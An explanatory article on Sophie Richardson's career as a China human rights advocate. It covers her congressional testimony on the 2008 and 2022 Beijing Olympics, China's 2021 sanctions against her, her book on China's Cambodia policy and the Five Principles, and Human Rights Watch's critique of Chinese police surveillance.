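# Sophie Richardson: China scholar and human rights advocate

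## Her career and the work of a China director

Sophie Richardson is an American political scientist and human rights advocate who works on China. Since January 2025 she has been co-executive director of Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD), a network of Chinese and international groups, founded in 2005, that documents abuses and supports activists in China. From 2006 to 2023 she worked at Human Rights Watch (HRW), a New York-based organisation that investigates human rights abuses worldwide and presses governments and companies to end them. There she oversaw research and advocacy on China.

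Much of her public work concerns noninterference, China's professed foreign policy principle that no state should involve itself in another's internal affairs. She has also argued about the limits that human rights law sets on state surveillance, and about how to hold officials accountable for crimes against humanity, which are grave acts such as murder, torture, persecution or unlawful imprisonment committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

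### Education and posts

Richardson earned a BA from Oberlin College, a certificate from the Hopkins-Nanjing programme, which Johns Hopkins University and Nanjing University run jointly, and a doctorate from the University of Virginia. When it announced her appointment, Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2025) said that she first visited China in August 1989, two months after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. Over the following decades she lived in or often travelled to Beijing, Hong Kong, Kunming and Nanjing. She speaks Mandarin and wrote *China, Cambodia, and the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence*, a book on Chinese foreign policy published by Columbia University Press. Her employers' published biographies list no post between her doctorate and 2006.

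Those biographies usually list her as HRW's China director from 2006, which is slightly simplified. Human Rights Watch's *China-Africa Summit*, a press release from November 2006, gives her title as deputy Asia director, and in 2008 she was Asia advocacy director. The staff biography, Human Rights Watch's *Sophie Richardson*, does date her oversight of the China work to 2006, so she seems to have had the job before she had the title.

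She left HRW in 2023, probably in the autumn. According to Organiser's *UN member states should "not vote for China" for seat at UNHRC* (2023), she was still its China director in early October, when she was telling governments that they could refuse to vote for China's return to the UN Human Rights Council. On 11 October, UNC Press Blog's *Upcoming Events for FAR FROM THE ROOFTOP OF THE WORLD* (2023) listed her as "of Human Rights Watch" for a book talk at the Wilson Center in Washington two weeks later. Erwich and Steiner's summary of that talk, *Book Talk* (2023), described her only as an expert on human rights issues in China. That would fit a departure in October but doesn't prove one.

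She spent 2024 as a visiting scholar at Stanford University, researching how democracies respond to Beijing's abuses. On 2 January 2025 she started the CHRD post, which she shares with Renee Xia, the network's founding director. Richardson concentrates on research, advocacy and communications. She is also senior China advisor at Climate Rights International.

### How Human Rights Watch works

HRW began in 1978 as Helsinki Watch, which monitored whether the Soviet Union was keeping the human rights promises it had made in the 1975 Helsinki Accords. The basic procedure is still much the same. Researchers interview victims, witnesses, lawyers and others with direct knowledge, and compare their accounts with laws, official notices and other government documents. They then write a report assessing the government's conduct against treaties or pledges it has accepted. The report ends with recommendations,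 each addressed to someone who can act on it, such as a ministry, a foreign government, a UN body or a company. Staff then take the recommendations to those people, the press and legislatures.

The 2006 release on Africa shows how specific the demands can be. As Chinese leaders opened a summit in Beijing with more than 30 African countries, Human Rights Watch called on China to suspend any aid that Sudan could use in its campaign against the people of Darfur, and to press President Omar al-Bashir to admit UN peacekeepers. It also asked China to stop selling censorship technology to Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe. An outsider could later check whether China had met any of these demands, which would be much harder with a general appeal to respect human rights. Richardson argued that China's claim not to interfere in other countries "doesn't square with staying silent while mass killings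 go on in Darfur."

As China director, Richardson contributed more by supervising research and deciding, with others, what to ask for and whom to ask than by gathering evidence herself. Climate Rights International's *Sophie Richardson* describes her old job as directing the China team and overseeing dozens of research projects, on subjects ranging from the forced resettlement of Tibetan nomads to labour abuses by Chinese state-owned companies in Zambian copper mines. No one person does the fieldwork for all of that. The letterhead of Human Rights Watch's *Letter to President Obama re ASEAN Summit* lists Richardson as China director and Maya Wang as a researcher, and Human Rights Watch's *Maya Wang* credits Wang with the original research on Chinese mass surveillance. So when Richardson presented a finding to a parliament or a newspaper, she was often presenting evidence that colleagues had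 gathered, and she usually spoke for the organisation as a whole.

### The 2008 Olympics

Richardson testified to the US Congress before both Beijing Olympics and asked for different things each time.

Beijing made promises about human rights in its bid for the 2008 Summer Games, which it won in 2001. The secretary general of the bid committee said the Games would improve "all social conditions, including education, health, and human rights," and the bid documents promised journalists freedom to report on the Games without restriction. *The Impact of the 2008 Olympic Games on Human Rights* (2008), the transcript of a hearing held by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China on 27 February 2008, includes both pledges. The commission is a US body of legislators and officials that monitors rights in China.

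Richardson told the hearing that the situation was not improving and that some abuses were happening specifically because of the Games. She still thought pressure could work, arguing that the Chinese government badly wanted a good review from abroad, especially from the United States, and would make some progress to get one. She partly blamed the situation on Washington, whose public criticism had grown quieter over the previous decade.

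Most of her requests therefore concerned what Americans should do while in China. She asked members of Congress and senior officials to speak publicly about abuses there and, where it was safe for everyone involved, to visit people under arrest for challenging the government. She said the president could attend a dissident's trial or visit an unregistered church. If Washington resumed its human rights dialogue with Beijing, she wanted it to insist on timelines and benchmarks, which earlier rounds had lacked. She also wanted Olympic sponsors to give public assurances that their business in China did not contribute to abuses. She ended by suggesting that the administration publicly reconsider whether the president should attend the opening or closing ceremony, but only if the crackdown showed no sign of easing.

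The chairman, Sander Levin, raised an objection with the witnesses, quoting a former US official who said the Chinese "tend to respond badly to public pressure." Robin Munro of China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group in Hong Kong, thought foreign governments had less and less influence in Beijing anyway, and worried that the controls put in place for the Games might become "the new normal" afterwards.

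HRW's position hardened over the next months, as Chinese forces put down protests in Tibet. Richardson told Frykholm (2008), in *Failing on human rights*, that HRW was now asking heads of state to hold off accepting their invitations until China met certain conditions. Beijing had invited more than 100 of them, which was not normal Olympic practice, and she saw the invitations as "a bid for approval." In an August HRW statement, reprinted in Scoop's *China*, Richardson said the Games had "prompted a rollback in some of the most basic rights" in China's constitution and in international law. President George W. Bush still went to the opening ceremony, so the pressure she wanted was never really tested.

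### Xinjiang and the 2022 Olympics

By the time Beijing prepared to host again, the main human rights issue was Xinjiang, in northwestern China. In 2017 the authorities there began mass detentions of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people, and other Turkic minorities. In August 2018 UN experts voiced alarm at credible reports that China was holding a million people or more. HRW concluded that the Chinese government was committing crimes against humanity. In early 2021 the US State Department also found genocide, which means certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part.

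In 2015 HRW had opposed Beijing's bid for the 2022 Winter Games. On 18 May 2021 Richardson testified again, this time at a joint hearing of the same commission and the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives. She began her statement, *China, Genocide and the Olympics* (Richardson, 2021), by comparing the China of 2008 with the China of 2021. In 2008 HRW had hoped that independent activists could continue and perhaps expand their work, but most of them were now in prison or exile, or had disappeared into state custody. Observers had also assumed that one authoritarian leader would hand over to the next on a routine schedule, but now nobody could predict when Xi Jinping might leave power. She said that no one in 2008 could have imagined the mass detention of Uyghurs or the reach of the new surveillance technology.

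She also said that the authorities had used the 2008 Games to expand their domestic security apparatus, roughly as Munro had feared. The statement gives no figures for this, and the apparatus might well have grown without the Olympics, but the rest of the comparison doesn't depend on this claim.

Her requests this time went to four groups:

- **Governments** should hold a diplomatic boycott, meaning that no senior officials would attend. They could celebrate their athletes at home, before departure and after the return. They should also brief everyone travelling to the Games on China's record, prepare for Chinese surveillance of the teams' private communications, and be ready to defend athletes who spoke their minds.
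- **The International Olympic Committee (IOC)** should carry out human rights due diligence, which under UN principles adopted in 2011 means assessing its own operations and supply chains for abuses. Richardson conceded a difficulty here. The IOC had made its clearest human rights commitments only after awarding Beijing the Games, and both it and Beijing held that they did not apply to 2022.
- **Sponsors and broadcasters** should do the same for their own part in the Games. Few of them had shown any public concern, she said, and she urged the two commissions to summon the companies to appear before them and answer questions about it.
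- **Athletes** should be free to compete, after briefings from groups such as HRW on the conditions they would find.

Richardson therefore thought that ministers should stay away from the Games but that athletes should compete. Her stated reason was that athletes were not responsible for awarding the Games to China or for its human rights record. Her 2008 remark about the invitations helps explain why ministers should stay away. If a host government invites foreign leaders to be seen with them, their absence denies it something it wants without penalizing people who have trained for years to compete. She also pointed out that athletes had recently been effective campaigners for human rights, and they can hardly campaign at an event they have skipped.

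Others at the hearing wanted more. Representative Chris Smith, one of the co-chairs, said in his opening remarks that the choice was to "find a new host city—or boycott" (Smith, 2021, *China, Genocide and the Olympics*). His case has some force, because a diplomatic boycott leaves the competition, broadcasts and sponsors' money in place. If a government really is committing genocide, sending it a full team but no ministers can look like a small gesture. Moving the Games would have hurt Beijing far more, but only the IOC could do that.

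The IOC did not reply to the invitation to testify in May. It responded in July, after the commission wrote to IOC president Thomas Bach asking him to postpone and move the Games unless the abuses ended. In its statement, reported in Radio Free Asia's *Olympic Body 'Remains Neutral' Concerning US Commission's Call*, the IOC said it "must remain neutral on all global political issues." It said that awarding the Games to a country implied no view of that country's human rights standards, and that it had "neither the mandate nor the capability" to change a sovereign state's laws, which was a matter for governments.

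This answer does little to address Richardson's request, because due diligence concerns the IOC's own purchases and contracts, which are plainly within its mandate. It would be a reasonable reply to someone who wanted the IOC to reform China. On the eve of the Games, an IOC spokesperson told Axios that the sporting sanctions against apartheid South Africa had followed broad international agreement, with UN backing, and that the IOC could not take such a position alone (*The IOC stays silent on human rights in China*, 2022). That argument concerns excluding a host or moving the Games, so it does not address due diligence either.

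Executives from five sponsors of the Games, Airbnb, Coca-Cola, Intel, Procter & Gamble and Visa, testified before the commission on 27 July 2021. They said that their companies followed the UN principles and had no say in where the Games took place. Radio Free Asia reported that only Intel's representative answered yes when a congressman asked whether they would press the IOC to move or delay the Games.

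Richardson had the most success with governments. In December 2021 the United States said it would send no official delegation to the Winter Olympics or the Paralympics, citing "ongoing genocide and crimes against humanity in Xinjiang." SportsTravel's *IOC President Says U.S. Diplomatic Boycott of Beijing Olympics* lists Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as following within days. As she had recommended, all four kept their officials home but let their athletes compete in 2022. Many others had also asked for this, and members of the House had proposed a diplomatic boycott in July, so there is little basis for crediting her testimony with the result. The IOC called the attendance of officials "a purely political decision for each government" and welcomed the athletes' being able to take part.

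### The sanctions of July 2021

On 23 July 2021, two months after her testimony, China sanctioned Richardson under its new Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which allows countermeasures against foreign sanctions.

The announcement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Decision to Impose Sanctions* (2021), covered six individuals and one organisation. Besides Richardson they were:

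- Wilbur Ross, a former US commerce secretary
- Carolyn Bartholomew, chair of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission
- Jonathan Stivers, former staff director of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China
- DoYun Kim of the National Democratic Institute and Adam King of the International Republican Institute, two American organisations that promote democracy abroad
- the Hong Kong Democratic Council, an advocacy group

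Beijing said it was responding to US actions over Hong Kong. A week earlier, the US government had warned businesses about the growing risks of operating there, and the Treasury had sanctioned seven deputy directors of the Chinese central government's office in the city. The ministry called the warning a groundless smear and said the sanctions were illegal and severely interfered in China's internal affairs. It called its own measures, which also listed seven names, "reciprocal countermeasures."

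It is less clear why Richardson was one of the seven. She had never run American sanctions policy. *PRC Sanctions Human Rights Watch China Director*, an article in the surveillance-industry trade publication IPVM, quotes Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, as saying that the law covers anyone "directly or indirectly involved" in devising or carrying out measures against China. That is broad enough to include a witness at a congressional hearing. The ministry did not answer when IPVM asked why it had picked her. IPVM connected her selection to HRW's findings on Xinjiang, which is plausible, but the ministry's announcement concerned only Hong Kong.

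Richardson thought Beijing wanted to "lash out at critics," as it had long done with exiled democracy advocates and Uyghur activists, and that officials did many such things for "an audience of one," meaning Xi. She said the two countries' sanctions were not equivalent because American human rights sanctions rested on credible evidence of conduct defined in law. She learned of the Chinese sanctions when a colleague passed on a report from Xinhua, the state news agency, and told IPVM that she had received no notice from the Chinese government. HRW said it would continue documenting abuses in China as before.

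The law allows the authorities to bar the people they list from the country, freeze their property there and forbid anyone in China to do business with them. The authorities can also extend the penalties to spouses and immediate family, and take "other necessary measures". In practice, the sanctions affected Richardson's travel. According to Chinese Human Rights Defenders, they ended her regular stays in China almost 32 years after her first.

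## Noninterference and her book on China and Cambodia

Before she joined HRW, Richardson spent several years at the University of Virginia studying why Communist China treated Cambodia as it did. Her master's thesis there, *Constructivism and the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence* (2001), examined China's contemporary role in Cambodia under the supervision of Michael Smith. Brantly Womack, Jeff Legro, Dale Copeland and Chen Jian advised her on her doctoral dissertation, *China, Cambodia, and the Five Principles of peaceful coexistence* (May 2005). The dissertation rests heavily on interviews that she began in August 2002, so the earlier thesis can't have used them. Columbia University Press published the resulting book in 2009, with a 2010 copyright date.

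Constructivism is the view that ideas and identities shape what states want. Two countries with the same wealth and equally dangerous neighbours might behave differently because they have learned different things from their histories. Realists expect less variation because they reason that, with no authority above them, all states must look after their own power and security. A Marxist explanation of Chinese policy would start from ideology and predict that a Communist government will help other Communists take power.

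The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian Communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled the country as Democratic Kampuchea from April 1975 to January 1979, and well over a million people died under it. According to the publisher's summary, Richardson's *China, Cambodia, and the five principles of peaceful coexistence* (2010) examines why China would jeopardize its relations with the United States, the Soviet Union, Vietnam and much of Southeast Asia to sustain this movement, and why it later gave hundreds of millions of dollars to postwar Cambodia, a small country with little to offer in return.

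The summary somewhat overstates the first half of the puzzle. China had fallen out with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, so it had little to lose in that relationship, and after 1979 the United States also opposed Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia. But China did fight a war with Vietnam, and its association with Pol Pot badly damaged its reputation.

### The Five Principles

Richardson's answer is the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, China's stated foreign policy rules since the 1950s. In an interview about the book with Columbia University Press, she explained what they mean in practice:

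- Mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity means that each state accepts the other's authority over its own territory. China will not give up its claims to places it regards as its own, such as Tibet and Taiwan.
- Nonaggression means that states do not attack each other. Richardson thought China "extremely unlikely to attack other countries."
- Noninterference applies in both directions. Foreigners have no right to get involved in Chinese politics, and Chinese officials have no right to get involved in anyone else's.
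- Equality and mutual benefit means that large and small states deal with each other as equals and both gain. China therefore relies on trade and aid without conditions.
- Peaceful coexistence means that states with different political systems can live side by side. Another country's type of government, level of development or location has little bearing on how China conducts relations with it.

She gave these policies in one run, without assigning each to a principle, and some of them could sit under more than one.

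### The argument

The argument starts with the Party's history. Its leaders developed these ideas during the 1940s and refined them as they came to power, drawing on how they thought other countries had treated China. A scholarly review with the same title as the book, *China, Cambodia, and the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence*, points out that the principles were also practical, because they helped a weak new state protect its sovereignty against stronger powers while it made friends among other poor countries with similar histories.

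Richardson then argues that the leaders meant what they said. In her dissertation, she treats security as subjective and based on experience, so governments with different experiences will seek it in different ways. A government whose country has been invaded might reasonably feel safer if every country respected borders than if it had to police a sphere of influence.

Richardson still has to show that these beliefs affected China's policy. A policy's agreement with a principle is weak evidence that the principle shaped it, because the same policy may also serve self-interest. She therefore looks at the options China turned down. She says Beijing considered the policies that neorealists, who explain a state's behaviour mainly by the distribution of power around it, would call logical, and consistently rejected them. Her argument depends mostly on this claim.

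Four chapters of the dissertation test her argument on Cambodia, and shorter studies cover India, Albania and Afghanistan. That is a fairly narrow base for her conclusion that the Five Principles make Chinese foreign policy "not only comprehensible but also predictable." Lowell Dittmer, a political scientist at Berkeley, stated her finding more cautiously in an endorsement that the bookseller Fishpond reproduces, saying that Chinese policy is based on principle "not always, but most often."

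She explained the principles without endorsing them. According to the publisher's summary, they may not be "right" in a moral sense, and before the book came out she had criticised China for citing them as a reason to stay silent about Darfur.

### Cambodia from 1954 to 2002

The book begins with the Geneva Conference of 1954, which ended France's war in Indochina. Cambodia was by then an independent monarchy under Norodom Sihanouk. Richardson finds that over the next 16 years China gave Sihanouk diplomatic and financial help and did not cultivate Cambodia's Communists, the opposite of what a Marxist explanation would predict.

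Later research supports her account of what China did, but gives much less support to her explanation of why. *The Chinese Communist Party's Relationship with the Khmer Rouge in the 1970s* (Wang, 2018) draws on memoirs by Chinese officials and by members of the Huayun, a network of ethnic Chinese revolutionaries in Cambodia. The network's core, an overseas branch of the Chinese Communist Party, kept its distance from the Khmer Rouge and had scarcely any contact with them before 1966. But its leader, Guo Ming, attributed this to the war in Vietnam. He said Beijing had told him to work inconspicuously and help keep Sihanouk in power, because that would assist the fight against the Americans in South Vietnam. Sihanouk was letting the Vietnamese Communists hide and move supplies on Cambodian territory.

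The network is also hard to reconcile with noninterference itself. Its members had infiltrated Chinese-language newspapers and community groups, and Guo recalled that the Chinese embassy directly oversaw the newspapers, schools and associations. One member said that in 1967 the embassy had the network warn two left-wing politicians that they were about to be arrested, and both fled to the Khmer Rouge's jungle bases. *Peasant Worker Communist Spy*, an essay on the memoir of Vita Chieu, a former Chinese intelligence agent in Cambodia, notes that there were other such agents there. So China was friendly to Sihanouk's government while running a covert organisation in Cambodia.

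In March 1970 General Lon Nol overthrew Sihanouk. China brokered a united front between Sihanouk and the Khmer Rouge, and supported their government in exile. Richardson takes this as evidence of China's commitment to sovereignty, and her reading has some merit. If Sihanouk was still the rightful head of state, China was helping a legitimate government recover its country. Otherwise it was arming one side in a civil war, which is a very clear case of interference. According to Wang, China gave the Khmer Rouge assistance worth 316 million yuan from 1970 to 1974, and gave North Vietnam 5,041 million.

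China's aims also changed. In late May 1973 Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, proposed restoring Sihanouk to power in Phnom Penh, which Chinese leaders had been hoping for. In early June China agreed to pass the proposal on to the Cambodians, but by 18 July it was no longer willing to do so.

There are at least three explanations for this reversal. Kissinger blamed the US Congress for removing his bargaining power by legislating a halt to American bombing in Cambodia. The historian Zhai Qiang pointed to growing clashes between the Khmer Rouge and the Vietnamese Communists, which made a Khmer Rouge government look less likely to side with Hanoi. Wang attributes the reversal mainly to Mao Zedong's wish to protect the reputation of the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval he had launched in 1966, and to his hostility to the more moderate premier, Zhou Enlai. It is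 hard to say which explanation is right, but the Five Principles don't do much to explain the reversal, because they didn't change between June and July.

The Khmer Rouge took Phnom Penh in April 1975 and emptied the city. They were now the government, so under a strict reading of noninterference China could arm them and say nothing about how they ruled. In June Mao told Pol Pot that China was "not qualified to criticize you," but his reason was that the Chinese party had made too many political errors of its own, not that it should stay out of Cambodia's affairs. He also told Pol Pot that he was "basically correct." A Chinese official who worked on Cambodia recalled that Mao recommended the Khmer Rouge's measures to other Communist parties. Zhou was more careful. Already ill with cancer, he warned the Khmer Rouge not to go too fast, according to the review that shares the book's title.

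Wang's most direct criticism of Richardson concerns Cambodia's ethnic Chinese. There were about 430,000 of them in 1975, and the historian Ben Kiernan estimates that half died in the next four years. Wang found no sign that Beijing ever raised their treatment with the Khmer Rouge, even on behalf of the Huayun members who had served the Party for years. Noninterference could explain that silence, but a general rule should also have applied to Vietnam, and in 1978 China made a major issue of the ethnic Chinese who were leaving that country. The obvious difference is that Cambodia was China's ally, while Vietnam was becoming its enemy. This seems to be the strongest single objection to Richardson's account, because it compares China's response to the same issue in two neighbouring countries in the same period.

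Vietnam invaded Cambodia in late 1978 and captured Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. China then attacked Vietnam. In *Surrealpolitik*, Mertha (2012), a political scientist who studies Chinese bureaucracy, calls this the first full-scale war between socialist states. Through the 1980s, China backed a Cambodian resistance coalition that included the Khmer Rouge. Richardson sees this too as a defence of sovereignty, and Vietnam had indeed invaded Cambodia. But China's own invasion of Vietnam is hard to reconcile with nonaggression, and rivalry with Vietnam and its Soviet ally would also have given China reason to back the resistance. Mertha calls China's original alliance with Democratic Kampuchea a "strategic necessity" that came out of the Sino-Soviet split and China's nervousness about Vietnam.

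Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, talked about it the same way. When the journalist Oriana Fallaci asked him about Pol Pot in August 1980, he replied that the question was "Who fights the Vietnamese?" and that only Pol Pot's forces really did.

The last period, from 1991 to 2002, fits Richardson's argument best. The Soviet Union collapsed, China and Vietnam restored normal relations, and the old reasons for competing over Cambodia became much weaker. China nevertheless built a close relationship with a Cambodian government dominated by its former enemies. In her account, China still saw Cambodia as vulnerable to foreign economic and political encroachment. A realist could reply that China wanted friends in Southeast Asia and could win over Cambodia with little effort. But neither simple hostility to Vietnam nor loyalty to the Khmer Rouge can explain why China befriended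 people whom Vietnam had put in power.

### What the interviews can show

Richardson needed to talk to the people involved to find out which options Chinese leaders had rejected. *Researching Sino-Cambodian Relations* (Richardson, 2012) describes how she conducted more than 80 interviews, about 60 of them in the first year with people who had served in Southeast Asia at some time between 1950 and 2000. The foreign ministry did not make it easy to learn who had served where, so she depended on retired diplomats to introduce her to their former colleagues. One of her best days included a four-hour lunch with half a dozen of them.

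She asked why they had chosen one policy over another, and almost all could describe in some detail how they and their government had seen the situation. Their accounts are valuable evidence because published policy statements usually give the official reason for what a government did but rarely list the alternatives.

Some of Richardson's interviewees were extremely defensive about China's support for the Khmer Rouge, while others readily called it a terrible decision. One who had been in Cambodia in the mid-1970s broke down crying and could not finish. A few decided partway through that Richardson must be an American agent, but kept talking.

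She was asking people to explain decisions 20 to 40 years old, and noninterference is a convenient explanation in hindsight because it presents silence about mass killing as a matter of principle. Mertha quotes Chinese scholars of Cambodia as saying "We were very much opposed to their domestic policy but supported their foreign policy," a separation he considers misleading. In January 2010 China's ambassador in Phnom Penh went further and claimed that Chinese assistance had been limited to "food, hoes, and scythes." Wang found no formal criticism of Khmer Rouge policy from 1970 to 1978 by the Chinese party officials who managed the relationship. The first he identifies is a telegram from the Chinese embassy dated 7 January 1979, the day Phnom Penh fell.

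Some of Richardson's interviewees condemned the policy, which suggests they weren't only trying to protect their government. But they may still have misremembered why the leadership adopted it, or never have known, so their criticism doesn't settle what the original motive was.

Richardson found her sources largely through networks of retired diplomats, and only four of the sources had served in the Phnom Penh embassy under Democratic Kampuchea. Wang shows that the Communist Party's International Liaison Department, which dealt with foreign Communist parties, took the lead in relations with the Khmer Rouge, while the foreign ministry had a secondary role. Diplomats handled relations between states, where the Five Principles were the official language, and probably saw less of the party channel, where officials talked about revolution.

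Richardson was open about most of these limits. She asked interviewees how they had reported to Beijing at the time, and a few gave her copies of documents that broadly matched their accounts. But the main archives remained closed, and she wrote that their contents "might easily rebut much of what I and others now think we know." Aid figures were unreliable because different agencies published them for different periods and often announced the same package several times. The Chinese academic journals on Southeast Asia that she searched had almost nothing from mid-1966 until 1977 or 1978, a gap that includes the Khmer Rouge's rise to power in 1975.

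### Reviews and the question of influence

Scholars who reviewed the book liked its sources. A review with the same title as the book praised Richardson's extensive use of Chinese-language material and her interviews with officials and academics who had first-hand experience. Fishpond quotes Xiaorong Han, who called the book "informative and insightful" in *China Review International*, and Kenton Clymer, who thought it added "important dimensions" to the understanding of modern Cambodia. In a jacket endorsement, the historian David Chandler credited her with "hundreds of interviews," though she claims considerably fewer.

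The more serious disagreement came from people studying the same events. In *Brothers in Arms* (2014), Mertha asks why China could not influence a far weaker state that depended on its aid. He argues that China's influence in a given area depended on how well organised each side's bureaucracy was there, and he tests this on three kinds of aid, which Ngeow's review, *Brothers in Arms* (2015), summarises.

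The first was a military airfield. The Khmer Rouge army was relatively well organised, and it overruled China's choice of site. The second was the repair of an oil refinery at Kampong Som, on the coast, which failed completely. Several Chinese ministries shared responsibility for it, and the Cambodian side had hardly any working organisation. In his 2012 article Mertha reports that the refinery project's Cambodian manager was 19 years old, and that in six weeks of 1977 the regime arrested some two dozen people from the refinery, port and power units, then tortured and executed them all. China did better with the third, foreign trade, because its own agencies were well coordinated and purges had weakened the Cambodian ones.

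Mertha gives little attention to Richardson's explanation that Beijing put the principle of noninterference above its own interests. Chung's review of *Brothers in Arms* (2015) says that Mertha "brushes her argument aside." Chung suggests that China may have been unwilling to use its influence, which is closer to Richardson's view. The Chinese worried, for example, that putting the airfield near the Vietnamese border would look provocative, but they helped build it there anyway. John Ciorciari, who interviewed former Khmer Rouge cadres, also found that China was cautious. The Phnom Penh Post quotes his study as saying that China "trod gingerly" even when Khmer Rouge policies embarrassed it and invited war with Vietnam.

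China's attempts to moderate the Khmer Rouge in 1978 help show whether it was unable or unwilling to restrain them. In July, as a Vietnamese attack looked increasingly likely, Deng urged the Khmer Rouge's military chief, Son Sen, to abandon "sectarian" policies and form a united front. In September he criticised Pol Pot directly for excessive radicalism. The Khmer Rouge responded by intensifying their purges. This failure of persuasion supports Mertha's view. But China increased its aid at the same time and never threatened to cut it, so nobody knows what its strongest form of pressure would have achieved. Wang doubts that it would have worked. He also thinks Deng was mainly worried about Cambodia's ability to fight Vietnam, in which case China's reluctance to cut the aid may have had nothing to do with principle.

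Of the three cases, trade is the hardest to reconcile with Richardson's argument. Mertha writes that China was able to "colonize" the Cambodian trade bureaucracy, especially its procedures. If China was holding back on principle, one would expect it to have held back there too. Richardson could fairly answer that trade procedures are very different from domestic politics, and that she never claimed China would refuse every kind of influence.

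Chinese aid may no longer buy so little. Ngeow notes that in 2012, when Cambodia chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, it sided with China over maritime disputes and prevented a joint statement for the first time in the organisation's history. Strangio, Li and Li (2024), in *Local rivalries, foreign entanglements*, emphasize Cambodia's domestic politics in explaining its closeness to China. Small states can turn out to be more useful than the book's puzzle assumes, though the events of 2012 are not evidence that China planned for them when it gave aid in the 1990s.

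### Where she thought policy was heading

In her interview with Columbia University Press, Richardson said people used the phrase "Five Principles" less often, but the principles still set the boundaries of Chinese policy. She cited large amounts of unconditional aid, resistance to institutions such as the International Criminal Court, and what she called a "near-hysterical" reaction when world leaders met the Dalai Lama. She thought the underlying beliefs had also survived, including a sense of victimhood and wariness of other countries' intentions.

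Her one caveat was that rising nationalism might force the Party to take "a more visible, aggressive stance." If public feeling at home can push China's leaders away from the principles, the principles alone don't make its policy predictable, contrary to what her dissertation had said. The caveat has held up better than the prediction. Richardson later accused Beijing of interfering abroad, although it still invoked noninterference against foreign critics, as when it sanctioned her in 2021.

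## Police surveillance and the right to privacy

In 2017 Richardson, on behalf of HRW, called on Beijing to halt two police data projects because international human rights law limits what any government may collect about its own people. One was a national database of voice recordings. The other was the Police Cloud, a system that combines records from many agencies and companies so that police can track people and predict their actions.

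Richardson called for a moratorium with conditions for ending it. In a Human Rights Watch release on the Police Cloud, she said the government should stop until China had "meaningful privacy rights and an accountable police force." In another on voice recordings, she said police should stop gathering biometric data, or bodily measurements that identify a person, "until legal protections are clear – and clearly reliable." Human Rights Watch accepted that police may sometimes collect such data lawfully. But the conditions were demanding, because accountable police need courts or other bodies that can overrule them, and the Communist Party controls China's courts. A halt on these terms could therefore have lasted indefinitely.

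Neither release credits the underlying research to Maya Wang, HRW's researcher on Chinese surveillance, or to anyone else by name.

### Necessity and proportionality

HRW took its legal standard from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. In 2014 the United Nations human rights office explained how to judge whether an interference is permissible:

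- **Legality:** a public and precise law must set out who may conduct surveillance and in what circumstances.
- **Legitimate aim:** the surveillance must serve a purpose such as preventing crime or protecting national security.
- **Necessity:** it must have some chance of achieving that aim, and no less intrusive method may be available.
- **Proportionality:** the damage to privacy must not outweigh the benefit.

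The government has to prove all this. Collecting and keeping communications data interferes with the right to privacy even if no one looks at it.

The test is much easier to apply to a targeted investigation than to mass collection. In *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism*, Emmerson (2014), the UN's special rapporteur on that subject, explained that a targeted investigation begins with suspicion of a particular person. A judge or senior official can therefore examine the grounds for it and weigh the intrusion against what investigators expect to learn. Mass collection begins without suspicion, so a reviewer has no individual facts to weigh and can only ask whether the whole programme is worth its effect on everyone.

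Finding some criminals is therefore not enough to justify mass collection. The UN office said such collection should be judged by its effect on everyone whose data is collected, relative to the harm threatened. Emmerson left open the possibility that counter-terrorism could justify such a programme, but only if the government showed publicly and in detail what benefits it had produced.

Both UN reports followed revelations about digital mass surveillance, and Emmerson's dealt mainly with American and British programmes, so this test was not designed to single out China. HRW also argued that some of the police practices lacked a basis in Chinese law. China's Criminal Procedure Law let police take biological samples from victims and suspects in a criminal investigation, but Chinese law did not authorise them to take biometrics for minor administrative offences. This makes it harder to dismiss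 HRW's criticism for applying a treaty that China hasn't ratified.

### The Police Cloud

In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, ordered the construction of provincial Police Clouds as the basis for a national database. Human Rights Watch (HRW) studied tender documents from 2015 to September 2017, in which police bureaus describe the systems they want companies to supply. The documents came from Jinan, Tai'an and Weihai in Shandong province, Yancheng in Jiangsu province, and the city of Tianjin. HRW chose these places because their documents were public and because Shandong and Jiangsu claimed to have some of the most established systems, so the places may not be typical. Tender documents are good evidence of what police wanted to know about people, but weaker on what the finished systems could do.

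The city of Weihai planned to combine 63 types of police data with 115 types from 43 other government departments and industries. The outside data included patients' names and illnesses, the names and grievances of people who had complained to the government, social media usernames, and the senders, recipients and declared contents of parcels. Much of the Police Cloud's data carries a national identification number, so software can connect a person's medical history with their deliveries and travel. Police in Xuzhou, Jiangsu, bought internet browsing data and online shopping records from third parties.

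Police could then search the combined records for relationships. In Jinan, the system would let them find anyone who had travelled twice with a person of concern, or had gone to internet cafés with such a person more than twice. It would also alert them when someone with a home in the area frequently stayed in a local hotel.

The ministry calls the people it most wants to watch "focus personnel" and divides them into seven categories: petitioners (people who complain to the authorities, usually about official abuses), those who "undermine stability," people involved in terrorism, major criminals, people involved with drugs, wanted persons, and people with mental health problems who "tend to cause disturbances." Several of these are normal subjects of police work, but petitioners are using an official complaints procedure, and police can decide that almost anyone undermines stability. Police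 don't have to tell people they have been designated, and there is no legal way to contest the designation. Tianjin's tender document also described monitoring "people who have extreme thoughts" and "Uyghurs from South Xinjiang."

HRW quoted an example from the newspaper *Shandong Legal Daily*. At 12:54 on 17 September 2015, a drug user whom the paper called Mai went to stay at a hotel in Dongying, Shandong. A Police Cloud service called "Morning at 8," which sends officers a daily digest, texted the local police. HRW inferred that the system had recognised Mai from a record of drug use. Officers went to check on him, discovered that his sister had been punished for "endangering state security," and placed him under special monitoring.

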